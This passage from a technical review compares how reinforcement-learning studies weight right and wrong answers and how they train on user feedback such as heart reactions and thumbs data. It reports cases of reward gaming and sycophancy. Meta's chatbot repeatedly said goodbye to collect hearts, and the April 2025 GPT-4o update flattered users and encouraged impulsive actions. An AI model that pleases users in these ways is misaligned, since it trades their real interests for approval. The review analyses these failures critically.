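Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from its mistakes alone. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers. Standard algorithms for this, such as PPO and GRPO, use both right and wrong answers. The model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answers. One version learned only from right answers and another only from wrong ones. A weighted version used both but gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

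The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. "1 try" is the accuracy of a single answer, and "256 tries" is the share of problems for which at least one of 256 answers was right.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
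| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100.0% |
| Weighted | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |

Training on wrong answers alone raised single-try accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points without reducing the share of problems solved within 256 tries. Training on right answers alone lowered that share by 5.7 points, because the model concentrated on solutions it had already found. Weighting wrong answers heavily therefore helped mainly when the model had many tries. With one try, the weighted version only matched PPO on MATH and AMC23. On AIME 2025, which has just 30 problems, the weighted version solved only one more problem within 256 tries than training on wrong answers alone. The comparison also didn't include the same algorithm with equal weights,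 so it doesn't isolate the effect of the factor of 0.1.

Penalties work better here than on stored user feedback because the model keeps writing new answers. If a penalty moves probability to another wrong answer, the model will soon produce that answer and the program will penalise it too. A classifier that moves a rejected hockey post from "autos" to "motorcycles" gets no correction until it is redeployed and users react again.

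Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training only on wrong answers, by penalizing them, works better for some models than others. With Qwen3-8B-Base, this training eventually produced garbled text because repeated penalties moved probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. Training only on right answers taught the same model to guess answers without working them out. Of the weightings they tried on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the best gave right answers half the weight of wrong ones.

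In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on medical questions, which have no single correct answer. They scored four responses to each question, partly by similarity to a reference answer, and treated those at or above the group's average as positive. On a set of urology questions, weighting positive responses 0.2 times as much as negative ones worked best. On a second dataset, two settings with this same ratio (0.2 to 1 and 1 to 5) scored 0.754 and 0.793 for similarity in meaning, so small differences in score between ratios mean little in these experiments.

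### Weights that change during training

Tang and colleagues also tested a schedule. They doubled the weight of the least likely fifth of tokens in right answers and the most likely fifth in wrong ones. The extra weight then shrank steadily and disappeared after 200 of the 300 training steps. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score on three mathematics tests was:

| Extra weight on selected tokens | Average score |
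|---|---|
| None | 48.3 |
| Constant | 51.8 |
| Fading | 53.2 |

Most of the gain came from choosing which tokens to emphasise, and the schedule added 1.4 points. These scores are probably somewhat high, because Tang and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks. Their reason for gradually reducing the weight is specific to this kind of training, in which the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different token probabilities. Heavy penalties widen that gap until training becomes unstable.

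EAPO instead ties the positive weight to entropy, here the model's uncertainty about the next token:

positive weight = 0.2 × current entropy / initial entropy

The negative weight stays constant, but if the entropy halves, the positive weight falls to 0.1, which slows the loss of variety. Zeng and colleagues conclude that fixed weights cannot achieve the same balance, but their results don't support this. On the urology questions, EAPO's average score was 0.664, compared with 0.662 for negative-only training. The best constant ratio scored higher than EAPO on both single-answer measures, with 0.337 against 0.330 for overlap in wording and 0.983 against 0.973 for similarity in meaning.

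CAPO, described earlier, starts with positive examples and then uses both positive and negative ones. These three methods change the balance between them for different reasons and in different directions. None is designed to phase out the positive signal the way Sharma and colleagues' formula does. They offer little support for using that formula on a classifier.

### Training on live reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on the heart emoji ("Love") that users can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses received one. To predict these reactions, they trained a model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and counted every response without a heart as a negative example. Silence therefore counted as rejection, rather than as approval as in the "Bohemian Rhapsody" example, although most users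 who left no heart had probably not rejected anything.

They then used the predicted chance of a heart as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). Each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
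| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million responses. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user showed no sign of leaving. Han and colleagues also found that the heart predictor sometimes penalised justified refusals, and that the safety score fell in both versions trained on hearts.

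### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's account doesn't give the reward weights or the size of each change's effect on sycophancy, so the case doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed.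 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Adding a reward can dilute the others. When Meta gave hearts a weight of 0.3, helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54%.

The update looked good on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users. Those results relied partly on thumbs data, the same kind of signal used to train the update, so they were poorly suited to revealing its flaws.

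The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good.

### Approval from users who cannot see the result

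*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) measured the effect of mistaken approval in 127 simulation runs where the true outcome was known. In each run, which lasted from two weeks to a year, a small language model did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted.

When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also built a separate model to judge attempts by the user's reaction. In a simulated online shop, one version treated polite remarks as approval even when they came from users who had given up, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training on those remarks. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict and ignored vague reactions. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the runs trained on true outcomes. By day 60 they had declined to the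 level of self-judging because too few attempts were accepted, although most of the accepted ones were still successes.

In Kongsilp's customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Interpreting the reactions better would not have supplied the information the customers lacked. Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, the share of failures among the accepted attempts closely predicted the final result (a rank correlation of −0.81). Because the customers were simulated, the 80% is weak evidence of how often real customers thank an assistant that has failed.

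### What transfers to a classifier

The low positive weights used in reinforcement learning should not guide the choice of α. With summed losses, weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on right answers would correspond to an α of 0.91 and 0.83, so each rejection would count ten or five times as much as a confirmation. On SST-2 with the pilot's error rates, false rejections start to outweigh correct confirmations when a rejection counts more than 3.17 times as much. The programs that check answers in the reinforcement learning studies rarely reject a right one. Much of the benefit of low positive weights in those studies also came from keeping alternative answers available for later tries, whereas a classifier usually shows one prediction and has one right class.

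The danger of diluting a trusted signal does apply to classifiers. In Sharma and colleagues' split of the data, 1% of the examples trained the seed model and 79% went to users' devices. If every example in the combined sets had equal weight, the correctly labelled seed examples would make up about one-eightieth of the total. Giving them a fixed share of the total weight would keep their influence from shrinking as feedback accumulates.

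Classifiers can also learn to predict what users like instead of what is correct. A music assistant might increasingly choose popular songs that people are happy to hear even when they asked for something else, and its confirmation rate would rise. In other products, users may not see the result at all. If a filter puts a real message in the spam folder and the user never opens that folder, the user cannot reject the prediction, so developers should not count the lack of a rejection as a confirmation.
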